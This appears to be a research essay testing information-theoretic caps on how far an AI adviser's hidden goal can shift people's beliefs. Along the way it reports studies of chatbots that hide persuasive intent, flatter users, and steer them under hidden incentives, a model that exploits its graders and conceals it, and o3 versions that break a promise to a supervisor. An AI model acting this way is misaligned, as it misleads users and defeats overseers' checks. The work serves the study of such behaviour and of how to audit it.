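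Disclosing a hidden goal can leave most of its influence in place. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book from a catalog. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, people chose one 22.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products lowered this to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Yet the score under the repaired cap falls to zero, because the label makes the sponsorship part of the public task instead of a hidden goal.

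### Agents that learned to hide their goals

If B includes everything the person comes to believe, an AI raises I(H;B|E,T) just by revealing its hidden goal, so the measure counts that disclosure as leakage.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents on a very similar quantity and saw what it did to their behavior. Training maximized

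average reward + β · I(A;G|S),

where A is the agent's action, G its goal in that round of the game and S its current state. Written out,

I(A;G|S) = Σ p(g) Σ p(s|g) Σ π(a|s,g) log [π(a|s,g) / π(a|s)],

with the sums running over goals, states and actions. Here π(a|s,g) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its goal is g, and π(a|s) is the same probability averaged over goals. The quantity is zero if the agent acts the same way whatever its goal. A positive β pays the agent a bonus for behavior that gives its goal away, and a negative β makes it pay a penalty.

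Their first game took place on a five-by-five grid, with the goal in either the top left or the top right corner. One agent, Alice, knew which corner, and a second agent, Bob, had to work it out by watching Alice. With the bonus, Alice moved sideways toward the goal on the first step. With the penalty, Alice went straight up for as long as possible before turning. Both routes were equally short, but Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had trained with the penalty.

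In the second game, there were two doors, and Alice could pick up either the key to the correct door, which revealed her goal, or a master key that opened both doors and so hid her goal, but lay on a longer path. Without a penalty, Alice never took the master key, and Bob, who started closer to the doors, won or tied nearly every time. With the penalty, Alice took the longer path to the master key from about half of the starting positions, and Bob won or tied much less than half the time.

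In the grid game, the penalty did not completely remove the goal's influence. Alice still headed for the same corner and got there just as fast, but an observer could tell where she was going only later. This weakens the defense a supporter of the cap could offer, that it is meant to produce an adviser whose messages are the same whatever its goal. Strouse and colleagues meant the bonus for agents working with a friend and the penalty for agents competing with a foe. An adviser trained to satisfy the cap would get the penalty, with its own user in Bob's place as the foe.

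### An adviser that says who pays it

The natural fix is to count only beliefs about the question and leave out beliefs about the adviser. To test it, suppose that either the water company or a seller of bottled water pays for the AI, with equal probability. The water company wants residents reassured, and the seller wants them alarmed. The AI either pushes the answer its payer wants or reports the truth, and it may or may not say who pays it.

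A resident who hears nothing about the payer still believes whatever the AI says. A resident who knows who the payer is ignores any claim that suits the payer and believes the rest.

| What the AI does | False beliefs about the water | Bits, beliefs about the water only | Bits, all beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, keeps payer secret | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Pushes, says who pays | Never | 0 | 1 |
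| Reports truth, keeps payer secret | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Reports truth, says who pays | Never | 1 | 1 |

When the count includes all beliefs, saying who pays the AI always adds a full bit. So under a cap of 0.1 bits, an honest AI could mention its payer in at most a tenth of conversations.

The narrower count works well for the pushy AI. Once residents know who pays it, they ignore it and stay at 50%, so the payer no longer affects their beliefs about the water.

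Counting only the flow from hidden goals fails for the honest AI. On a day when the water is safe, residents disregard the good news from the company's AI and stay at 50%, but they believe the same news from the seller's AI because it goes against the seller's interest. Their belief about the water now depends on who the payer is, which raises the honest AI's score above zero. The AI can bring its score back to zero by keeping the payer secret. In this example, secrecy would even leave residents better informed, but they can't know that the AI is honest, so their caution is reasonable. The narrower count therefore still discourages disclosure when people use the information disclosed.

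Even so, it is the better of the two counts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people took advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward risky investments. For about half of them, the interface flagged the AI's manipulative tactics and named the incentives behind them. People moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the harmful belief without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. Their trust in the AI's good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. If a tester had compared this AI with one that had no hidden objective, the disclosures would probably have narrowed the gap in beliefs about the question and widened the gap in beliefs about the adviser. A count of all beliefs could easily make the disclosures look harmful.

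The disclosures in that experiment came from the interface, which had access to the AI's own plan for each reply. A language model that could read only the conversation produced labels that hardly agreed with those of human annotators. Outside the laboratory, the adviser or its owner may be the only one able to make the disclosure, and the cap gives them a reason not to.

Concealment can also improve the score of an AI that really is steering people. Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot in one group to hide its persuasive intent. People then chose sponsored books 40.7% of the time instead of 61.2%, and 14.6% of them reported noticing any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded without that instruction. These are choices rather than beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies. Under open persuasion, learning that someone chose a book raises the probability that it was sponsored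 from 20% to 61.2%, which is worth

0.612 log₂ (0.612/0.2) + 0.388 log₂ (0.388/0.8) = 0.58 bits.

The figure is 0.16 bits under concealed persuasion. The chatbot that hid its intent should score lower, because it steered fewer people. But a limit of 0.2 bits on this figure would rule out the chatbot that people had some chance of noticing and allow the one that most of them missed.

### Flattery in every version

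The same-push pair still scores zero, because both hidden goals leave residents with the same belief.

Flattery may work like this in practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Talking to a flattering model left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the model again, which suggests why models trained to please users would all end up flattering them. If every version of a model flatters people equally, a tester who compares versions with different hidden goals will not detect the flattery.

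*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which seven model families agreed with a user's wrong opinion between 46.6% and 95.1% of the time. If the two extremes were versions of one model with different hidden goals, and users believed whatever they heard, the users' beliefs would carry 0.23 bits about which version they had talked to. If both versions agreed 95.1% of the time, the figure would be zero. A developer could therefore satisfy the cap by making the less sycophantic version as sycophantic as the other.

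Adding a truthful AI to the comparison would expose the shared influence. An AI that always calls the water safe matches a truthful one on safe days and differs from it on unsafe days, so the two together score 0.5 bits. But to test for flattery this way, a tester would first need a model that doesn't flatter, and these may be scarce. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes tests of medical models in which even the best proprietary model gave in to users' biased suggestions about 46% of the time. Someone would also have to decide how much agreement is too much. Requiring a minimum of evidence also catches the same-push pair, without needing a second AI for comparison.

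### Finding hidden goals to vary

Strouse and colleagues built the games their agents played, so they knew every possible goal, and in the grid game they made the two goals equally likely. An auditor of a real system has to make up both the list of goals and their probabilities, and the score depends on both. Padding the list lowers the score just as lopsided probabilities do. If the list has 100 equally likely goals, 99 to favor different brands of kettle and one to invert the water test, the AI scores 0.08 bits and passes a cap of 0.1. With nine brands on the list instead of 99, the same AI would score 0.47 bits. Padding doesn't affect the worst-case form of the cap either, but that form also covers only the goals that someone thought to list.

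An experimenter can at least choose hidden goals and write them into the AI's instructions. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, did this with GPT-4o and 1,035 people who wanted everyday advice. They randomly gave the model a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful incentive was to make the person dependent on the AI. People who talked to a model with a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the belief that incentive favored.

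Shen and colleagues' results support the cap's focus on beliefs rather than wording. They scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion, and compared nine of the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). An auditor who scanned transcripts for manipulative language would have learned little about how much the AI had influenced anyone. But counting bits doesn't separate the harmful incentive from the prosocial one, because both were hidden and either could move beliefs.

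Instructions are easy to vary because they are a separate input, like the secret in a computer program. But a goal that a model acquires in training lies somewhere in the network's weights, mixed up with everything else the model has learned, and nobody knows how to swap it for another goal and leave the rest alone. Auditors may not even know what the goal is. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of a model that exploits biases in the systems that scored it during training and conceals that it does so. In the original exercise, four teams had to investigate the model to look for its objective. An auditor working from a prepared list of possible goals could easily have left this one out.

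One practical substitute is to vary what the model believes about its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether models pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, instead of what users or developers want. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so the researchers changed what the model believed the grader rewards:

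1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards some behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behavior.

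The measure is the difference between the two rates:

rate (grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − rate (leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

The second party is necessary because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that everyone else wants what the grader wants, and change its behavior to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the two beliefs are equally likely, whether the model breaks its promise gives 0.50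 bits of information about which belief it holds in the late version, and 0.02 bits in the early one. Under a cap of 0.1 bits, the early version would have passed and the late one would have failed.

To estimate I(H;B|E,T) from there, a tester would have both copies advise people on the same question with the same evidence, and record what the people came to believe. The tester would not need to locate the goal inside the network. The method seems to work roughly as intended, since it usually identified the right party when Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four coding tests.

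The substitute has gaps too. It compares only the parties that the researchers wrote documents about, so it could miss a stronger influence on the model. The fake documents may also change more than the intended belief. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. If the two copies behave alike, the model may be indifferent to its grader, or the training on documents may not have worked. A commenter on the forum post about the study proposed using the method to look for sycophancy or secret loyalties, but thought more capable models might recognize the documents as false.

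It also misses constant influence, as the original measure does. A model that broke its promise 87% of the time regardless of what it believed about the grader would score zero, because there would be no difference between the two copies.

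## Does counting only influence that bypasses the evidence repair it?

Counting only the influence that bypasses the evidence lets an honest AI tell people as much as it likes, and under favorable assumptions it gives the wrong result only for the same-push pair. But someone has to separate the evidence from the rest of each message, and the AI still chooses which evidence to send.

The repair is based on the idea that people ought to change their minds in response to evidence. If an AI's goal changes a resident's belief about the water only by affecting which facts the resident sees, the repair does not count that influence. It counts and caps only influence that works by other means, such as flattery, pressure or a false claim.

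### Infiltration

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a formula for influence that enters a living thing without passing through its senses. Critch wanted a mathematical account of boundaries such as cell membranes, in the hope that it would help with several problems in AI safety. The account divides the world into the organism's inside, its surroundings and the boundary between them. The boundary has an active part, which the inside mostly controls (the organism's actions), and a passive part, which the surroundings mostly control (its perceptions). Infiltration at time t is

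I(inside and actions at t+1; surroundings at t | inside, actions and perceptions at t).

Critch combines these values over time, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. The formula measures how much knowing the surroundings improves a prediction of the organism's next state, given its present state and everything it perceives. A device that altered a person's brain directly would raise infiltration. If infiltration is zero, the surroundings affect the inside only through perception.

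Like the bit cap, the definition is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's particular preferences. It uses only information and causation, and Critch speculates that very different agents could therefore agree to respect boundaries. A later forum post, *agent membranes and causal distance*, also uses infiltration to measure how far something has pierced an agent's "membrane."

But a manipulative text has no infiltration at all:

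1. The AI writes a false message about the water, which changes the resident's screen. The screen is part of the surroundings.
2. Light from the screen changes what the resident sees, which is part of their perceptions.
3. The resident forms a belief from what they have just seen and what they already thought.

At step 3, the resident's perceptions already include everything the screen contributed, so knowing the screen's state doesn't help predict the belief. A true message scores zero for the same reason.

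Critch distinguishes between crossing a boundary and violating it. When two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary as long as each acts on its own decision rule. This distinction doesn't help with lies, because a resident who believes a lie is also following their own rule about whom to believe. Limiting infiltration might protect people from tampering with their brains, but to protect them from bad advice we need to distinguish the evidence in a message from everything else in it.

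### Bypassing reason

Many philosophers distinguish manipulation from other influence by saying that it bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If "bypassing" means avoiding deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the definition excludes almost everything, including all ten of the everyday tactics that open the entry, such as guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging. If it means influence that people don't notice, the definition leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. If it means any influence that isn't rational, the definition includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for a job interview.

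Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) rejects the approach entirely, arguing that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. Manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use good reasons whenever those work best.

In one of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those two months giving you sensible advice, making true claims you can easily check, and criticizing liars. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks they were manipulating you throughout, although you had good reason to believe everything they told you. In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that most voters don't. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, and wins. Gorin thinks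 she acted manipulatively, even if those policies are right and people voted for her because of them.

If Gorin is right, a cap that exempts evidence can't rule out all manipulation. The candidate is a bigger problem for the cap than the AI that is building up trust. That AI says the same things as an honest one, so no comparison of beliefs could tell them apart, and so far it has misled nobody about the world. If it later lied, the lie would count toward the cap. The candidate steers voters by choosing what to talk about, and the cap exempts that choice.

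More recent accounts still define manipulation by its relation to reason, but they don't require it to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later proposal by Gorin that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. It also quotes a similar proposal by Massimo Renzo that manipulation exploits people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. According to the entry, the problem is that there are several kinds of reasons, and these accounts are hard to assess until someone says which kind matters. For a factual question like the one about the water, the relevant reasons are presumably the evidence. But a tester would then have to judge what the evidence supports, and the cap was meant to avoid such judgments.

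### Permitted channels in computer security

Computer security has a version of the repair that doesn't need a theory of reason. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Readable messages arrive on its "red" side. The device sends the body of each message through an encryption unit and the header through a bypass, because the network's switches have to read the header. The "black" side rejoins the two parts and sends them out.

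Ordinary noninterference would forbid this device, because what arrives on the red side necessarily affects what leaves the black side. Rushby wants a rule that lets red affect black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. This rule is "intransitive" because red may affect the bypass and the bypass may affect black, but red may not affect black directly.

The test for ordinary noninterference deletes all of red's actions from the record of a run and checks whether black's outputs stay the same. The intransitive test, which Rushby takes from Haigh and Young, makes the same check but deletes only the red actions that are not followed by an action of the encryption unit or the bypass.

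For an AI adviser, the hidden goal corresponds to the red side, the person's belief to the black side, and the evidence to the bypass. The goal may then affect the belief, but only through the evidence. This leaves open what the bypass should let through, which Rushby calls "a separate problem" in a footnote. The problem is serious because a dishonest red side could hide the text of a message in the headers, and the device would send it out unencrypted.

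Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call this sort of trick a laundering attack. Suppose a payroll program may publish the average salary but no individual salaries. If it first overwrites every salary with the director's, the average it publishes is the director's salary. The program has used only the permitted channel but has still revealed a salary the rule was meant to protect. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe laundering as a principal concern for any system that deliberately releases some secret information.

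The remedy is to specify exactly what the program may release. *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* describes permissions, or "escape hatches," that refer to the secrets' initial values. The payroll program may then reveal the average of the original salaries, but overwriting them doesn't let it reveal anything more.

An AI that picks facts to suit its goal does much the same thing as the payroll program. The matching remedy would be to allow only evidence whose contents someone else set before the AI's goal could affect them, such as the town's complete water report. That would stop the AI from selecting evidence, but finding and sorting evidence is much of what people want an AI adviser to do.

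### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an agent's incentive to influence people instead of limiting the influence itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs. An agent can have an incentive to control something delicate only if a causal chain runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

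A path-specific objective breaks that chain in the calculation of the reward. Let Z(a) be the state of the delicate thing after action a, and let ā be some harmless default action. Ordinary training rewards the agent according to

U(a, Z(a)),

while a path-specific objective uses

U(a, Z(ā)).

The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

One of their examples is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing in the path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the calculation treats them as still on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing them then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way.

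Suppose that an AI earns a small reward for every glass of tap water that residents drink, and that their beliefs about the water are the delicate variable. The AI gets credit only for the glasses they would have drunk if it had said nothing, so it gains nothing by lying to them or by telling them the truth. That would make it the kind of indifferent adviser that Byrnes doubted could explain anything new. To exempt evidence, a designer would have to cut only the paths from message to belief that bypass the evidence. The AI could then gain by choosing evidence that leads residents to drink more, but not by pressuring them.

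Removing an incentive doesn't remove the influence, as Farquhar and colleagues show in a simulation of a system that recommends articles. They assumed that users become more interested in the topics they are shown. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce the system's accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate thing, here users' preferences, is also "stable," meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. They say that stability is hard to prove.

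A bit cap could complement this method, since it would measure influence whether or not the AI had an incentive to exert it. But the method shares some of the cap's difficulties. A designer has to observe people's beliefs, at least partly, and decide which parts of the world are delicate, which the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision. The designer also needs a causal diagram. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects that the objective uses, though a simulation can.

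### Splitting influence into two parts

The most developed mathematics for this repair comes from research on discrimination. US law sometimes lets an employer use a requirement that disadvantages one group if the job needs it. A coding test for software engineers might be an example. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, therefore split the influence of a protected attribute, such as gender, on a decision into a part that the permitted features explain and a remainder.

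The same split can apply to an AI adviser. The hidden goal H replaces the protected attribute, the evidence S that the AI shows replaces the permitted features, and the person's belief B replaces the decision. Dutta and colleagues write only about discrimination, and their theorems apply to an AI adviser only where their assumptions hold. For example, they assume that the other factors in the model don't affect the attribute. This is reasonable for gender and for a goal that a tester assigns by tossing a coin, but it is false for the AI that the health office instructs, because the state of the water determines that AI's goal.

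They define the total influence as I(H;B|U), where U is all the background factors that the goal doesn't affect. If the state of the water is the only such factor, this equals I(H;B|E), the measure that holds fixed all the evidence the AI has. The task is to remove the share that travels through the evidence shown.

I(H;B|S) looks like the obvious way to do this, and a method called partial information decomposition shows what is wrong with it. Suppose Ann and Bob each know something about three coin tosses, and a fourth coin serves to scramble one of them:

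- Ann knows the first toss, the second toss, and whether the third toss matches the fourth coin.
- Bob knows the second toss and how the fourth coin landed.

Together they know all three tosses, which is 3 bits. The first toss is **unique** information, because only Ann has it. The second is **redundant**, because both have it. The third is **synergistic**, because neither knows anything about it alone, but they can work it out together.

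A belief and the evidence shown can hold information about a hidden goal in the same ways. Writing Uni, Red and Syn for the amounts,

I(H;B) = Uni + Red,

I(H;B|S) = Uni + Syn.

So conditioning on the evidence shown removes the redundant information, as the repair intends, but it also adds the synergistic information.

Dutta and colleagues define the unique part as the smallest value I(H;B|S) can take when the relationships between goal and belief and between goal and evidence stay fixed, but the way all three fit together can vary. The rationale is that if the belief has unique information about the goal, there must be some situation where it helps to predict the goal better than the evidence does, and whether such a situation exists can depend only on those two relationships.

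### Three measures that fail

**Conditioning on the evidence can show influence where there is none.** Suppose the AI shows one encouraging fact if the water is safe, and adds another, about an award for taste, if its hidden goal is to reassure people, so it shows zero, one or two facts in total. The resident ignores them all and looks up the laboratory result on the town's website, so the AI's goal has no influence on what they believe. A tester then groups the conversations by the number of facts shown. In the group with exactly one, residents believe the water is safe only when the AI was not trying to reassure them. I(H;B|S) is 0.5 bits, five times a cap of 0.1, and all of it is synergistic. In the original example, an employer has a biased coding test on file but hires people based on their unbiased code samples.

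**Unique information can miss real influence.** It can never exceed I(H;B), so it is correctly zero in the example above. But I(H;B) is also zero for the report-or-invert pair, so unique information is zero there too. Dutta and colleagues describe the same case using a job advertisement that a company shows only to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. Men and women see the advertisement equally often, so seeing it carries no information about gender, yet the company has discriminated against every woman with a high score. They call this "masked" disparity. I(H;B|S) detects it if the evidence shown includes the fact that masks it, here the coding score.

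**Tracing paths can permit too much influence.** This approach changes the goal only along causal paths that avoid the evidence, and counts the influence as permitted if the belief stays the same. Suppose the AI shows zero, one or two encouraging facts as before, but its tone is gloomy when the water is safe and cheerful when it isn't. The tone cancels whatever the number of facts reveals about the water, so the resident always believes what the hidden goal favors. The goal affects only the number of facts, and the tone depends only on the water, so every path from the goal to the belief runs through the evidence. Tracing paths therefore counts all the influence as permitted. But the number of facts carries only half a bit about the goal, while the belief carries a whole bit. Dutta and colleagues argue that the remainder should be above zero, because the evidence alone can't account for all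 of that influence.

### Six properties

Dutta and colleagues use such examples to justify six properties that a measure of the remainder should have. For an AI adviser, they become:

1. The score is zero if the goal has no causal influence on the belief.
2. It is above zero if the belief has unique information about the goal that the evidence shown does not.
3. It is above zero in the masked case, but zero whenever the evidence shown fully accounts for the influence, even after allowing for the background factors.
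4. If nothing counts as evidence, the score equals the total influence.
5. Counting more things as evidence never raises the score.
6. If everything the AI sends counts as evidence, the score is zero.

I(H;B|S) always satisfies only the second and sixth. Unique information satisfies all but the third and fourth. The measure that Dutta and colleagues propose satisfies all six:

min Uni((H, U₁) : (B, U₂) | S).

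U₁ and U₂ divide all the background factors into two groups, and the minimum is over every such division. U₁ is for factors that have already masked the goal's effect by the time it reaches the evidence, and U₂ is for factors that mask it later. In the report-or-invert pair, the belief alone gives no information about the goal, but the belief and the state of the water together determine it. The measure is 1 bit whichever group contains the water, so it detects the inversion.

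To try the measures on the five pairs, we assume that every AI that speaks also attaches the laboratory's technical report, and that residents believe the AI's summary of it. We also assume that residents don't know the AI's objective, so any difference between objectives counts as hidden.

| Pair | How often the person ends up believing something false | I(H;B\|S) | Unique information | Causal measure |
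|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report or silent | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push yes or push no | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Report or invert | Half the time | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Instructed by the facts | Never | 0 | 0 | Not defined |
| Same push | Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only influence that bypasses the evidence lets the honest AI in the report-or-silent pair answer every question, even if its silent partner is hiding something. Counting only hidden goals did not allow this. The same-push pair still scores zero.

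The zero for the honest AI is slightly too lenient, because residents may never have opened the laboratory report. These measures test only whether the evidence shown could account for the belief, so they cannot distinguish residents who understood the evidence from those who took the AI's word for it.

The size of a score above zero also has limited meaning. Dutta and colleagues point out that the properties they require of the measure mostly determine when it should be zero and which way it should move, so other measures with a different scale could satisfy them too. A score of zero means that the evidence shown can account for the influence, but the theory gives no way to tell how much harm 0.1 bits of influence beyond that would do.

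### Why observed data aren't enough

The proposed measure requires knowing what causes what. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed only from the observed data can have all six properties. Their proof gives two situations that produce identical data, but the score must be zero in one and above zero in the other.

A version for the water question has two AI systems, each with two equally likely hidden goals, A and B. In every conversation the AI shows one true fact that points toward "safe" or toward "unsafe," and either endorses it or dismisses it as misleading. Residents believe whatever an endorsed fact suggests, and the opposite of whatever a dismissed fact suggests. With goal A, both systems choose a fact that points the right way and endorse it. With goal B, they differ:

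- The first system chooses a fact that points the wrong way and dismisses it, so residents still reach the truth.
- The second system chooses a fact that points the right way and dismisses it, so residents end up wrong.

| Goal | Fact points to | AI's comment | Resident believes | Water, first system | Water, second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Endorses | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A | Unsafe | Endorses | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
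| B | Safe | Dismisses | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| B | Unsafe | Dismisses | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

Each row occurs in a quarter of conversations with either system, so recording the goal, the fact, the comment and the belief gives the same data for both, however many conversations are recorded. The first system's goal has no influence on what residents believe, so its score must be zero by the first property. The second system's goal reverses the belief, so its score must be above zero by the third property. No formula that uses only the first four columns can give both results.

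The tester needs the last two columns, or some other way of holding the water fixed while the goal changes. Assigning the goals by tossing a coin doesn't help, since the goals in this example are already random. Holding the facts fixed is easier with an AI than in hiring, because a tester can give the same AI the same facts with different instructions, while nobody can change an applicant's gender and leave everything else about them alone. The tester still can't hold fixed everything a resident already knows and feels, and goals acquired in training are hard to vary.

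### Evidence chosen by the AI

Exempting a coding test makes sense partly because the employer sets it, not the applicant, and a court can ask whether the job needs it. An AI adviser chooses its own evidence and may choose it for its effect on the person's belief, so exempting that evidence would also exempt the adviser's choice of it.

All three measures therefore give a score of zero to the earlier pair of AIs that reassured or alarmed people by showing only the two facts that suited them. The prosecutor's slanted inquiry would also score zero, because the judge's belief depends only on its findings. Philosophers have noticed the same gap in accounts that treat information as harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even trying to influence people purely by informing them might be manipulative because of which information is presented. Nutrition labels, for example,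 might subtly lead people to choose food for health rather than taste.

An AI's choice of evidence can even hide a lie. In the report-or-invert pair, the result depends on which of the two AIs attaches the laboratory report:

| Who attaches the report | I(H;B\|S) | Causal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Neither | 0 | 1 bit |
| Only the truthful AI | 0 | 0 |

As before, I(H;B|S) misses the lie in the last row because the report's presence already identifies the AI. The causal measure has all six properties but also misses the lie. The lying AI could therefore lower the score from 1 bit to zero by leaving out the report that contradicts it.

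A tester could close this gap by fixing the evidence in advance and requiring both AIs to show it, as in the security remedy. The tester would still have to separate the evidence from its presentation, and a single sentence can contain both. In another of Gorin's cases, a very ill 90-year-old insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile and doesn't intend to provide. The doctor could tell her that 90% of patients survive it, but he instead tells her that 10% do not. Both statements are true. She decides against the treatment, and Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her.

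As with the insurance summaries, the effect of the wording counts toward the cap only if the evidence is the number and not the sentence. But here there is no neutral sentence to use as a standard, because a doctor has to give one rate or the other, or put one of them first. Two honest AIs that happened to differ in which rate they give or put first would get the same score as two that chose their wording to steer people.

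The doctor might stay under the cap anyway. If 80% of patients accepted the treatment after hearing the survival rate and 50% accepted it after hearing the death rate, their choices would carry only 0.07 bits about which rate they had heard.

Other sentences can't be divided at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but feels intimidated and agrees to take it. The doctor's statement may be true, and a patient might want to know it. But it also creates the pressure, and no rewording could give the patient the information without the pressure.

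## Does requiring that evidence gets through repair the cap?

Requiring a minimum of evidence rules out silence, the same-push pair and some slanted inquiries. But an AI that reports the opposite of the truth under every objective meets both the cap and the minimum, and leaves everyone wrong. Ruling out that AI requires a measure of accuracy, and therefore a standard of truth, which the cap was meant to avoid needing.

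The new test keeps the ceiling on hidden goals and adds a second condition:

I(H;B|E,T) ≤ b, and

I(E;B|G = g) ≥ m for every objective g.

Under each objective taken separately, the person's belief must carry at least m bits about the facts.

### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, who measured contamination, also measure a second fault, which they call suppression. A program suppresses information when its output fails to convey something that the correct output would have conveyed. In symbols, suppression is

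H(correct output | actual output),

the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after seeing the program's answer.

One of their examples is a program that should add up ten numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A common programming mistake is to start one place late, which leaves out the first number. This suppresses exactly 1 bit, the entropy of the missing number. The opposite mistake adds an eleventh number, which an attacker may have set. If that number is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, it suppresses about 0.93 bits, because the correct total can't always be worked out from the output. An AI that summarizes a report can make both kinds of mistake, by leaving out a fact or by adding a false one.

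Clarkson and Schneider use three one-line programs to show that contamination and suppression can occur separately. Each program should output a trusted bit t. An attacker supplies the untrusted bit u, and n is random noise.

| Output | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| t and u, side by side | 1 bit | 0 |
| t XOR n | 0 | 1 bit |
| t XOR u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first program passes on everything the user wanted and adds something the attacker wanted, like an AI that reports the water test and then recommends its sponsor's kettle. The second loses the trusted bit without any help from an attacker, like an AI that answers at random regardless of its goal, so a ceiling on contamination would not rule it out.

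For an AI that should pass on its evidence faithfully, suppression is H(E|B), which equals H(E) − I(E;B), so requiring a minimum I(E;B) sets a maximum on suppression. However, Clarkson and Schneider's main measure treats the attacker's bit as unknown, while the joint test fixes the objective first. Someone who knows u can undo the XOR, so for them the third program suppresses nothing.

### The joint test on the five pairs

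Suppose the ceiling is 0.1 bits and the minimum is 0.5 bits.

| Pair | I(H;B\|E,T) | I(E;B) under each objective | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or silent | 0 | 1 bit, 0 | Minimum |
| Push yes or push no | 1 bit | 0, 0 | Both |
| Report or invert | 1 bit | 1 bit, 1 bit | Ceiling |
| Instructed by the facts | 0 | 0, 0 | Minimum |
| Same push | 0 | 0, 0 | Minimum |

The same-push pair now fails, because a belief that is always "safe" carries no information about the water. The minimum also gives each objective its own score, so in the report-or-silent pair the silent AI fails and the reporter passes. The two easy ways of meeting a ceiling no longer work, because a reporter that answers only 19% of questions conveys just 0.19 bits and an AI that answers at random conveys none.

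The AI that the health office instructs fails even though it never misleads anyone, because it has the objective of warning residents only on days when the water is unsafe. Under that objective the state of the water never varies, so no belief can carry information about it. A tester has to set the objective and the state of the water independently. An AI that reads the water test and ignores the office then conveys 1 bit under both objectives, with no influence from its goal, and passes. An AI that simply follows the office's instructions on what to say fails both conditions. Conditioning on the evidence could not distinguish these two AIs in ordinary use.

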